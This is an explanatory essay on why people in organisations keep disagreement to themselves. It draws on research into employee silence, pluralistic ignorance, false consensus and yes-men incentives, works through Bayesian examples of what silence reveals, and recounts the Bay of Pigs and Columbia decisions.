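People most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. But 35% had kept quiet about how their organisation worked or how to improve it, and 22.5% about their disagreement with a policy or decision. One man at a non-profit organisation said he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

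Their reasons mostly fit the comparison above. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion. Slightly more feared a social penalty, with 30% worried that people would see them as a troublemaker or complainer and 27.5% that they would damage a relationship. A woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

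Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labeled a "troublemaker" can do an employee lasting damage even if no manager decides to punish them. Coworkers trust the employee less and leave them out of discussions. The employee then has trouble getting information and cooperation, does worse work, and becomes less likely to be promoted. A rule against retaliation would not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone breaking the rule.

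Another 20% had kept quiet partly to protect someone else. One man didn't want to make his predecessor look bad just before he retired. Reassuring such people about their own careers would not get them to speak.

The sample was small and young, and the students knew the study's topic before they volunteered, so those with an experience to report may have been more likely to take part. The 85% also includes anyone who had kept quiet even once. But larger surveys suggest that the problem is common. UT Austin's article cites a study by Kathleen Ryan and Daniel Oestreich in which 70% of 260 people hesitated to speak up because they feared repercussions. The article also cites a study in which only 51% of employees at a large multinational felt safe speaking up most of the time.

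Executives may be especially unlikely to hear disagreement from their immediate subordinates. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which employees filtered what they told their superiors most when they hoped for promotion and did not trust their supervisor, although the evidence is inconsistent. People who report directly to a chief executive are often ambitious, and some are competing for that job.

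### How silence spreads through an organisation

In the interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet thought their colleagues knew about the same problem and felt equally unable to raise it. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, had already proposed an explanation for why staff throughout an organisation withhold concerns from those above them.

Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to top managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates, and who assume, without saying so, that employees mainly look after themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, they explain that such managers seldom ask for criticism. If staff object to a reorganisation, the managers assume that the staff are protecting their own positions or haven't understood the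 plan.

Staff discuss among themselves what happens to people who object. If someone criticises a project and later misses an expected promotion, colleagues may conclude that the criticism was the cause and spread the story, although plenty of uncritical people also miss promotions. Staff who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. Top managers may also take the lack of complaints as a sign of consensus.

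Morrison and Milliken assembled this theory from earlier research and did not test the whole cycle. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey suggests that many workplaces discourage criticism, but not that top managers' fears and beliefs are the reason. The theory is most useful for explaining why one friendly request for criticism may change little, since staff who have learned to distrust such requests may see it as another trap.

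### Rules that nobody tests

People also bring beliefs about speaking up with them when they start a job. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied these beliefs in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large company. Amy Edmondson says in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that they interviewed more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company and found that people withheld ideas for improvement as well as bad news. Many relied on rules that they took for granted:

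- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped create.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

Detert and Edmondson then developed survey questions to measure these beliefs. The beliefs helped predict who kept silent even after the researchers allowed for personality, attitudes and working conditions.

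Such beliefs are hard to correct because acting on them keeps people from testing them. An employee who thinks that objections end careers stays silent, keeps the job, and never learns how the boss would have reacted. Klayman and Ha's manufacturer, who advertised only on television, had the same problem. The employee's silence also leaves the boss's belief about the plan unchallenged.

Detert and Edmondson suggested that people learn the rules about speaking up early in life from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, found signs that workplaces matter too. In their survey of 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, people in the same team or organisation tended to share beliefs about these rules. The shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for silence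 even after the researchers accounted for how open the team's manager and the organisation seemed. The survey didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether they learned the beliefs at work or chose to join others who already held them. Either way, people who hold these beliefs will probably take time to speak up, even to a new manager who welcomes criticism.

### What happens to people who challenge

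*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) examined how managers respond to employees who challenge existing practices and to those who defend them. The Institute for Public Relations summarises the paper's three studies in *Upward Communication*.

One study used data from 281 restaurants and found that employees who defended existing practices received better performance ratings, while those who challenged them received worse ones. This alone doesn't prove that managers punish dissent, since people who are struggling in a job may have more complaints about how it works.

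The second study dealt with that problem by using a fictional employee. Forty-five business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported the current way of doing things. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply the new music department of a small chain of bookshops. Members who made challenging comments again tended to get lower ratings and less support for their ideas.

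Employees therefore seem to be right that challenging a plan counts against them, and challenges also seem less likely to succeed than support. But the experiments compared people who challenged with people who supported, while someone who doubts a plan is usually choosing between objecting and staying silent. Silent employees might not be rated as highly as supporters, so the gap in ratings may partly reflect a reward for support. A lower rating is also a much smaller penalty than dismissal, so the results don't justify keeping quiet about a serious danger.

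The managers who most dislike being challenged may lack confidence. The previous section described leaders who discount advice because they feel powerful. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) found support in two studies for another reason managers reject advice. Managers who doubted that they could do what their role demanded tried to avoid suggestions from staff, apparently to protect their self-image. Telling such a manager to be humbler would probably be a mistake.

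### A leader who talks too much

A leader can also reduce dissent just by using up the available time. The powerful leaders in research by Tost and colleagues seem to have done this. In one of the studies, 106 students in 20 teams took part in a computer simulation of a Mount Everest expedition, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture*.

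Another of their studies suggests that telling leaders everyone in the group has something unique to offer may be an easy remedy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports that leaders who were told this were more open to other people's contributions, and their teams did better. The leaders presumably listened because they expected to learn something. For the reasons given earlier about this group's work, independent researchers should repeat the test before companies rely on it.

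Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015) examined records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. They classified the countries by how far people there accept hierarchy. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died.

Anicich and colleagues think hierarchy helps a team coordinate but discourages junior members from reporting problems. A climber who notices the weather turning may say nothing to a leader who has decided to go on. In the researchers' survey, expert climbers also expected hierarchical teams to coordinate better and share less information.

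An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a country's average values don't show how any particular expedition worked. A climber from a hierarchical country may have had a relaxed leader. Countries also differ in wealth, climbing experience and the risks their climbers accept. Anicich and colleagues allowed for many such differences, and they found no similar pattern among people who climbed alone, which is hard to explain if climbers from hierarchical countries were just more reckless. The study is good evidence that something about groups from these countries mattered, but the evidence that it was silence is weaker because nobody recorded what the climbers said to one another.

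The higher success rate deserves as much attention as the deaths. Following a leader without argument can help when the plan is right and people need to act together, but it becomes dangerous when only a subordinate has noticed that the plan is wrong.

### The yes-men model

Some employees speak up but adjust what they say. Prendergast's 1993 model, introduced in the previous section with an analyst's market forecast, shows why this can happen even when the manager wants the truth and the employee isn't afraid.

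Suppose a manager and an employee each estimate how many months late a project will finish. The employee can make a better estimate by working harder, but the manager can't observe the effort. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that if nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, the manager can only reward the employee for reporting a figure close to the manager's own.

This works well as long as the employee has no idea what the manager's estimate is. Both are estimating the same delay, so the employee has the best chance of coming close to the manager's figure by working carefully and reporting honestly. But once the employee gets a hint of the manager's opinion, an honest report is no longer the best way to match it.

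Imagine that the employee's own work points to a delay of nine months, and a remark in the corridor suggests that the manager expects three. If the employee gives the two figures equal weight, the report says six:

(9 + 3) / 2 = 6

The manager, who does expect three months, treats the six-month report as independent and averages the two, getting 4.5 months. An honest report of nine months would have led to an average of six. The manager's guess is counted twice, so it makes up three-quarters of the final answer instead of half. The manager may also become too confident, because the two estimates seem to be only three months apart when the real gap was six.

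Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if they have all heard the same remark. Suppose five employees each privately estimate nine months but report six. If the manager averages their reports with the original guess of three, the result is 5.5 months, whereas honest reports would have produced eight. Consulting more employees who also report six would never raise the average above six.

The manager can't work back from the reported six months to the employee's estimate of nine, because the manager doesn't know what the employee heard. An employee who estimated seven months and thought the manager expected five would also report six.

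In Prendergast's model, employees have a reason to agree with their manager when their pay depends on the manager's opinion of their work. A fixed salary removes that reason, but it also removes a reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that a firm may still be better off giving up incentive pay to keep its employees honest.

The problem is smaller when the outcome is known soon enough to reward accurate estimates. If a project finishes within the year, the manager can compare the employee's estimate of the delay with the actual one. In a ten-year research programme, the manager may have only their own opinion to judge the estimate by when it is time to decide on pay.

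### Other reasons for saying nothing

People often stay silent for reasons other than fear. An employee may not care about a decision, may trust a colleague who knows more, may have a deadline that afternoon, or may have raised the point last week and seen no reason to repeat it. Knoll and colleagues acknowledge that a person who doesn't speak may have nothing to say, and they use "silence" only for deliberately withholding a view.

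Milliken and colleagues interviewed people about concerns they had kept to themselves, so the answers show why people hide disagreement, but not what share of the quiet people at an ordinary meeting are hiding any. A manager who assumed that every quiet person was afraid would also be mistaken, and would waste time on meetings about objections that don't exist.

Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that speaking up and withholding are separate behaviours, not opposite ends of one scale. A nurse can make many suggestions about the rota but never mention a surgeon's mistakes, while a colleague who offers few suggestions may be withholding nothing.

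They found that speaking up was more closely related to whether employees thought they could have an impact, while staying silent was more closely related to whether they felt safe. A company therefore can't count employees' suggestions to judge whether they are hiding serious concerns. A scheme that pays for useful ideas may produce hundreds of them without making anyone less afraid to report a failed safety test.

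### Making it safer to speak

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or disagreeing. Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors, and these teams performed better. Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was correlated with information sharing, learning and performance.

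Most of this research relies on surveys and correlations, so it can't show how much of the better performance comes from psychological safety. Success may make people feel safe, or a good manager may produce both. The evidence that psychological safety goes with open discussion is stronger than the evidence that training courses on it raise profits.

Edmondson's earlier research on hospital nursing teams found that nurses in the better teams felt able to report medical errors, while those in less effective teams kept quiet about errors they saw. A hospital that judged teams by the number of reported errors might therefore punish the best ones. If a manager makes it safer to report problems, reports should rise at first even if the work hasn't become worse.

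Edmondson argues in HR Magazine that safety and high standards are separate and that a team needs both, in reply to some managers' worry that a safe team will be lazy. A manager can reject poor work without making people regret having shown it. People who feel safe but face low standards are comfortable and have little reason to improve anything. When standards are high but people don't feel safe, they are anxious about speaking and hide their problems.

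Safety mostly lowers the penalty people expect for speaking up. To raise the chance that speaking up makes a difference, a manager also has to do something with what people say. Burris told UT Austin that many managers think respectful treatment and an open door are enough, but that staff need to be asked explicitly for their views and to see a response. A survey at Gray's credit union unexpectedly showed that employees thought they could take problems only to colleagues at their own level. The credit union set up a programme in which a committee reviewed suggestions and paid for those it used. It received 11 suggestions in the first month.

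By 2009, Dell staff had submitted more than 4,800 ideas to an internal website, and the company had carried out about 150 of them, or 3%. A rate this low need not discourage people if someone explains why the other ideas weren't used. Without an explanation, employees can't tell whether an idea was considered and rejected or just ignored.

### One ally

A person may need only one ally to disagree openly with a group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. People who faced a unanimous group went along with it in about 37% of these trials. When one partner answered correctly, participants made about a quarter as many errors.

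Even when the partner chose a line that was further off than the majority's, people made far fewer errors than when they faced the majority alone. An ally seems to help partly by breaking the unanimity, so that disagreement no longer looks strange. But if the partner went over to the majority halfway through, people gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner.

Asch's participants were comparing the lengths of lines among strangers, with no boss present and no job at risk. An ally in a company may be less effective, because a powerful leader can penalise two people as easily as one. But a second objector still helps, because the leader is more likely to take a shared concern seriously and will find it harder to dismiss as one person's bad attitude. Someone with doubts about a plan should therefore talk to a colleague before the meeting, and a colleague who shares the doubts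 can help by speaking second.

### Formal dissent channels

Some American government agencies have official procedures for disagreeing with a superior. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reviews them as models for a possible government-run AI programme. It distinguishes procedures that only inform leaders about a disagreement from those that try to resolve it. The second kind is more common where the disputes are technical.

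Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process, for example, an employee who thinks a reactor has a safety problem can submit the case to a three-person panel. Ideally, the panelists have expertise in the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal if the panel's decision seems inadequate.

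In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process to argue that the plant did not meet its licence conditions after new information emerged about nearby earthquake faults. The panel disagreed with him, and so did the agency's top staff official when he appealed. The rejection alone doesn't show that the process failed, because a fair panel will reject some objections. The advantage of the process over a conversation with a supervisor is that somebody has to examine the argument and answer in writing.

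The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. In January 2017, about 1,000 officials signed a message against President Trump's restrictions on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should "get with the program" or leave. The number of signatures suggests that people felt safer in a large group, and the response shows that having a channel doesn't make leaders welcome dissent. Even if nobody is punished for signing, such a remark can lead the next dissenter to expect a harsher penalty.

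According to Hastings-Woodhouse, fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using dissent channels, and retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies prohibit it. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, has said it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels. The number of known reprisals is a poor measure of how safe it is to dissent, because an agency where everyone is too frightened to file a dissent will have no reprisals.

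A channel for raising concerns should therefore reduce the risk for the first person who uses it. Clear legal protection would help, as would a panel whose members don't depend on the manager in question for promotion. A dissenter can also ask someone else to raise the concern without naming them, but in a small technical team the manager may still identify them if only one person could have noticed the problem.

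## What silence shows about agreement

Silence is evidence of agreement only so far as those who disagree would have spoken. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a company's staff disagree with a plan, and that nobody who agrees with it raises an objection. The leader asks for objections, and a particular employee says nothing. If d is the share of staff who disagree and s is the chance that someone who disagrees speaks up, the probability that this employee disagrees is

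d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)]

The numerator is the share of staff who disagree and keep quiet. The denominator adds the staff who agree, who are all quiet too. If those who disagree speak up 80% of the time, the chance that a silent person disagrees is 0.08/0.68, or 12%. If they speak up only 15% of the time, it is 0.34/0.94, or 36%, only slightly below the 40% the leader started with. The likelihood ratio of silence, in favour of agreement, is 1/(1 − s), where s is the probability that someone who disagrees speaks up. The ratio is 5 when s is 80% and about 1.2 when s is 15%. If nobody ever objects, it is 1, and the leader learns nothing by asking.

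In many meetings, people who agree also speak up, because praising the boss's plan is pleasant and safe. Suppose 40% of employees disagree with the plan and 15% of those object, while half of those who agree praise it. The probability that a silent employee disagrees is then 0.34/(0.34 + 0.30), or 53%.

How much silence shows about agreement depends on the share of doubters who speak up, which leaders are badly placed to estimate. Leaders usually find out that someone disagreed because that person told them, so nearly all the doubters they know about are people who spoke up. Because they don't know about the doubters who kept quiet, they may conclude that people in their organization speak their minds.

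### Twenty silent people

Silence from twenty managers can be much better evidence of agreement than silence from one, depending on why they are quiet. Suppose the leader wants to know whether only 5% of managers disagree with the plan or 40% do. This table gives the likelihood ratio of silence in favour of the 5% figure, under three invented assumptions about managers who disagree.

| Managers who disagree | One silent manager | Twenty silent managers |
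|---|---|---|
| Each speaks 80% of the time, deciding separately | 1.4 | about 990 |
| Each speaks 15% of the time, deciding separately | 1.06 | about 3 |
| All speak on 15% of occasions, and none on the rest | 1.06 | 1.06 |

In the top two rows the managers are independent, so their ratios multiply. In the bottom row, whether any of them speaks depends entirely on something they share, such as the boss's mood that morning or what happened to the last person who objected, so twenty silences are about as much evidence of agreement as one.

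A leader who starts from even odds and believes the top row when the bottom row is true becomes 99.9% sure that nearly everyone agrees, but should be only about 52% sure. Real groups probably fall between the rows, since managers under one boss have much in common but still differ in courage and in how much they have to lose.

Complete silence should also make the leader doubt that managers speak as freely as the top row assumes. If 40% of managers disagreed and spoke that freely, a group of twenty would all stay quiet about once in 2,200 meetings. So either few of them disagree or those who do are holding back. The leader can't tell which from the silence alone, but the group's other meetings might help. Silence is better evidence of agreement in a group that argued over last month's budget than in one that never argues.

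### People who have left

Some people who disagree leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of a company's 100 staff disagree with its direction and a third of them speak up. The leader hears 10 objectors, or 10% of staff. Then 15 of the 30 resign and the company doesn't replace them. If a third of the other 15 speak up, the leader hears 5 objectors among 85 staff, or 6%. Visible dissent has fallen from 10% to 6%, although nobody has changed their mind and 18% of the remaining staff disagree.

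The problem gets worse if the most outspoken people leave first. If all ten original objectors had been among the 15 who resigned, the leader would hear no dissent, even though 18% of the remaining staff disagree. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, so it loses its best critics when it most needs them.

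Most of the remaining 85 really agree. But their agreement is poor evidence that the direction is right, because resignations have removed much of the opposing opinion. A leader can partly correct for this by comparing the number of departures with a normal year's, since people also leave for money, family or a shorter commute. The leader can also ask the people who leave why they are going. They have less to fear than those who stay, although many still want a reference.

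### Why doubters think they are alone

Like the leader, a doubter in the room has to interpret the silence, and often concludes that everyone else is content. The result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt something but each believes the others accept it. Dale Miller's review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), describes an early example from a survey by the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

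The same thing can happen in a single room. In *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, a chapter first published in 1991, Miller and McFarland (2024) describe a lecturer who pauses to ask for questions. Most of the students are lost, but nobody raises a hand because they don't want to look foolish. Yet each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understand.

In 1987, Miller and McFarland gave participants a confusing assignment and let them go to the experimenter for help. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, those who admitted they hadn't asked for fear of embarrassment thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused.

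Miller gives two explanations. One is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how visible their feelings are. A confused student thinks the confusion shows, so when classmates look calm, the student infers that they are calm. The other is that we feel our own embarrassment directly but have to guess at other people's, so we tend to think we are unusually timid.

The illusion also affects people who do try to object. Someone who wants to avoid causing a scene will often only hint at their disapproval, yet believe they made it clear. Managers, for example, overestimate how clearly they deliver negative feedback, though not positive feedback. An employee who remarks that the schedule looks "a little ambitious" may go home believing they opposed it, while the boss remembers no opposition.

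*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* argues that the doubter's conclusion is unreasonable. Some philosophers have defended it on the grounds that what we see many other people do can outweigh what we know about ourselves. The paper gives the example of a dictator who treats those who cross him with great cruelty. All 30 of his advisers praise his new policy. An adviser who privately thinks it unsound can't reasonably conclude that the other 29 like it, because she knows they would praise it whether or not they liked it, as she just did. In the terms used above, their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.

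The classroom case is harder because embarrassment wouldn't silence every confused student. The paper recommends that a confused student who stays silent suspend judgement, since others may be doing the same. This seems too strict. If a fifth of confused students would normally ask a question, the lack of questions is weak evidence that should make the student slightly more confident that the others have understood, but not convinced that all of them have.

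Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors, who are board members from outside the company's management. The directors came from more than 200 midsized public corporations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The results supported the theory that when a company does badly, outside directors underestimate how many of their colleagues share their concerns about its strategy. They are then less likely to raise those concerns, and the board is less likely to change course.

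The effect was weaker on boards whose outside directors had similar backgrounds and more friendships with each other. This is surprising, because people usually blame a board's silence on its directors being too close. The effect was probably weaker because friends talk outside meetings and learn what the others think. Similar directors may bring a narrower range of opinions, but they seem to be better at sharing their doubts.

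The survey can't prove that misjudging colleagues caused the silence, because a director who has already decided to keep quiet may find it comforting to believe that nobody else is worried. Still, the result extends the idea from students to people whose job is to object. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* proposes that stock analysts also underestimate how many of their peers share their reservations about companies' plans to buy back shares.

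### Why leaders think others agree

Confident people tend to make a different mistake. They overestimate how many others share their view, which is called the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House reported four studies of it in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In the best known, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

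The false consensus effect is well supported. FORRT's *The "false consensus effect"*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that the large Many Labs 2 project successfully replicated it in 2018. Researchers disagree about whether the effect is a mistake.

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that your own choice is information about other people. Suppose you have no idea what share of students would wear the board, and consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Then you learn one student's choice, your own. By Bayes' rule, your best estimate of the share who would agree is now two-thirds if you agreed and one-third if you refused. The estimates of two rational students who made opposite choices would therefore differ by 33 points, compared with 29 points among Ross's students.

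So a gap between the two groups' estimates isn't enough to show bias. People go wrong when they have information about others' opinions and still give their own opinion too much weight. Suppose two managers have the same 20 honest answers about a plan, eight of them favourable. Using the same method, the manager who likes the plan should estimate that 43% of staff support it, and the one who dislikes it should say 39%. Each manager's own opinion is one answer in 21, so it should shift the estimate by only four points. In experiments, people given information about others' answers still favoured their own.

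Dawes's defence also applies less well to a chief executive than to a student, because it depends on the person being typical of the group. A chief executive who has spent a year on a plan, knows things the staff don't and will get the credit if it works is a poor sample of staff opinion.

Some false consensus comes from people interpreting the same question differently without realising it. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found a larger false consensus effect on questions that left more room for interpretation. A chief executive may be right that everyone supports "moving faster" but wrong about what each person would cut to achieve it.

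A confident chief executive and a doubting director at the same silent board meeting each have one piece of evidence besides the silence, which is their own opinion. The chief executive gives that opinion too much weight, treats the silence as further support, and becomes sure that the board agrees. The director ignores their own opinion and decides that nobody else is worried. By Dawes's reasoning, a director with doubts and no other information should expect about two-thirds of the board to share them, and should keep that estimate if the silence is uninformative. Both now believe that the board supports the strategy, and each can take the other's composure as confirmation.

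The two errors can occur in the same set of answers. Imagine a board of ten on which seven directors have doubts. The seven think that 30% of the board has doubts, and the other three think 10% does. The doubters give the higher estimate, as the false consensus effect predicts, but the average guess is only 24%, far below the true 70%. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes the test for pluralistic ignorance as a comparison between what members think on average and what they believe the group thinks, which a company could make by asking two questions.

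### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100. President Kennedy had approved the landing after weeks of meetings with his senior advisers.

There was plenty of disagreement in those weeks, much of it in writing. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent Kennedy memoranda opposing the invasion. Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote against it to his superior, Dean Rusk. But Schlesinger said little in the Cabinet Room. In his 1965 memoir he reproached himself for this and wrote that the meetings took place in "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Kennedy knew Schlesinger's opinion, but most of the others at the table probably didn't.

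The psychologist Irving Janis made the episode famous in 1972 as a case of groupthink, his term for how close-knit groups of capable people come to make bad decisions. One symptom he listed was an illusion of unanimity. As *A century of pluralistic ignorance* summarises it, each member mistakenly believes that everyone else agrees with the decision, so a group can adopt a plan that most of its members privately think misguided.

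Groupthink as a general theory has less support than this one symptom. Janis studied decisions he already knew had failed, which makes faults in the discussion easy to find. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had people rate historical accounts of group decisions, including Janis's, and found no support for his claim that closeness in a group leads to groupthink. Westphal and Bednar's finding about friendships is also evidence against that claim. Faults in the organisation and its procedures predicted groupthink better in the 1992 study. Kennedy's advisers can't have been very close, since he had been president for less than three months.

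Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using documents that hadn't been available to Janis. He argued that Kennedy was thinking hard about politics, including how it would look to cancel a plan against Castro that he had inherited from President Eisenhower. If so, more open dissent might have changed little. Schlesinger believed that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if one senior adviser had opposed it. Senator William Fulbright did denounce the plan to Kennedy and his advisers on 4 April, and the invasion still went ahead. But Fulbright was a guest from outside the administration, so his failure doesn't quite refute Schlesinger.

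### Columbia

The evidence on the space shuttle *Columbia* is better, because an official board investigated within months and had e-mails and recordings of meetings. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

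The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, describes what happened in between. A team of engineers analysing the strike wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras, and the board counted three separate requests. When Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard that someone was asking for pictures, she asked several managers, but not the engineers doing the analysis, whether they had a requirement for them. None of the managers said they did, and NASA dropped the request.

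One of those engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. On 24 January another manager summarised the engineers' findings for the Mission Management Team and left out most of their uncertainty. Ham restated the conclusion that the strike posed no danger to the flight, and the team moved on.

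Managers told the board that they hadn't heard the engineers' concerns. The board replied that this was partly because the managers had neither asked nor listened. It also found that the engineers had ended up having to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove anything without the pictures, so under this requirement people with serious doubts weren't entitled to raise them. That lowers s in the formula at the start of this section.

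William Langewiesche reported in *The Atlantic* that an investigator asked Ham how she sought out dissenting opinions. She replied that she did so when she heard about them. He said that dissenting opinions, by their nature, might not reach her, and asked what techniques she used to get them. According to the investigator, she had no answer.

Unlike the board, the managers did not know how the flight would end. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster, which gave the managers a reason for calm, though a bad one. The engineers didn't know whether the wing had a hole in it, and they wanted to look. Employees who are unsure may stay quiet because they don't exactly disagree with the boss, but "I don't know, and we could find out" was the most important thing anyone could have told the Mission Management Team.

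### When the rules count silence as consent

Ham and Kennedy had to guess what silence meant, but some organisations have a rule for it. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024), a paper from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of unanimous consent under *Robert's Rules*, a widely used manual for meetings. A motion can pass while most members say nothing, because anyone opposed had the chance to object. The rule saves time and settles what the group has decided, but it doesn't establish what the members think. Flater notes that it can lead to the Abilene paradox, in which a group adopts something none of its members supports.

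Flater treats a vote as a measurement. A split vote is a negative result, which is evidence that no consensus exists. When too few people vote, the result is null, an absence of evidence. Silence after "Any objections?" is close to a vote in which nobody cast a ballot. Calling that null is a little severe where objecting is easy, but it is a sensible default under a powerful boss. Flater goes further and says there can be no meaningful consensus where only one side needs the other's consent. Similarly, under European data-protection rules, an employer usually can't rely on a worker's consent to use their data, because the employer has more power.

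van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, studied groups in which every member has a veto and a proposal passes if nobody uses it. In their mathematical model, a member can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside. Someone who mildly favours it may stand aside because endorsing it in public has a cost. A mild opponent may do so because blocking isn't worth the trouble. A stronger opponent would gain from blocking today, but stands aside when that gain is smaller than the future cooperation a veto would put at risk. All three leave the same record.

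Silence can therefore increase even when opinions stay the same. If the members' future together becomes more valuable, more of those who disagree will stay silent. A chief executive whose senior team is better paid than ever, or keener than ever to keep working together, should expect fewer objections for that reason alone.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also work out how little a list of passed decisions reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee passed 100 proposals. The minutes show that someone stood aside on 20 and that every member actively supported 30. Someone may or may not have stood aside on the other 50, so the share of decisions on which somebody stood aside is between 20% and 70%. If the minutes record only that the proposals passed, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

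They compared the model with records of the Antarctic Treaty, whose members have governed the continent by consensus for more than sixty years. Among 366 working papers since 1991, members adopted 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement, but only 38% of proposals for something new, at the meeting where they first saw them. Members more often postponed the new proposals, or agreed to them without a formal measure, than openly failed to agree. A group can therefore adopt many decisions and still never settle important questions. The records can't show how much opposition the silence concealed, and new proposals may just need more work. An employee is also in a weaker position than a treaty member, who can at least block a decision.

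### Disagreements nobody has noticed

The doubters described so far knew that they disagreed. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrongly think they agree. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before starting work, and the engineer says yes. The lead means an old version that the client still uses, but a week later the engineer has prepared for the modern one. Encouraging the engineer to speak up wouldn't have helped, because the engineer had no objection.

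Liu and colleagues took transcripts of 18 real working meetings with 43 participants and had language models write multiple-choice questions about what the group had decided. Participants answered separately and, where their answers differed, judged whether the question had revealed a real disagreement that they hadn't discussed. Questions from the best of the three models, which the researchers had trained, revealed an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting. Questions from all three models revealed 87 different disagreements, nearly five per meeting.

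Eighteen meetings are a small sample, and a question designed to divide people may create a distinction they would never have needed. The study also didn't follow the groups to see whether the disagreements caused trouble. But participants accepted about 94% of the best model's divergent questions as real, so the problem is probably common.

The researchers also tested how well models could find disagreements planted in invented dialogues, a task similar to judging agreement from the minutes. The best of nine existing models scored 49.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A much smaller model's score rose from 28 to 75.8 when the researchers also gave it the speakers' private goals and assumptions. Knowing what the speakers were thinking improved detection more than using a more capable model to read what they had said.

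The planning for the Bay of Pigs also involved misunderstandings of this kind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that an early version of the plan had a "fair" chance of success. The general responsible for the assessment later said he had meant about 30%. Kennedy had also ruled out sending in American forces, but notes by Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, show that the planners expected him to relent if the landing was failing. Each side could leave the meeting believing it had an agreement.

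### Asking people privately

Private elicitation means collecting each person's view separately, before discussion or anonymously. In the simplest version, everyone, including the leader, writes down an opinion before anyone speaks. This makes people's answers more independent, as in the top rows of the table, and records doubts that might disappear once the first confident person has spoken. It doesn't reduce fear of the boss, though, if people sign their answers.

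The questions should be specific. People with quite different launches in mind can all answer yes to "Do you support the launch?" It is better to ask how likely the product is to work, or what result would justify a delay. If a manager writes "30%" instead of "a fair chance", the president is less likely to misjudge the odds.

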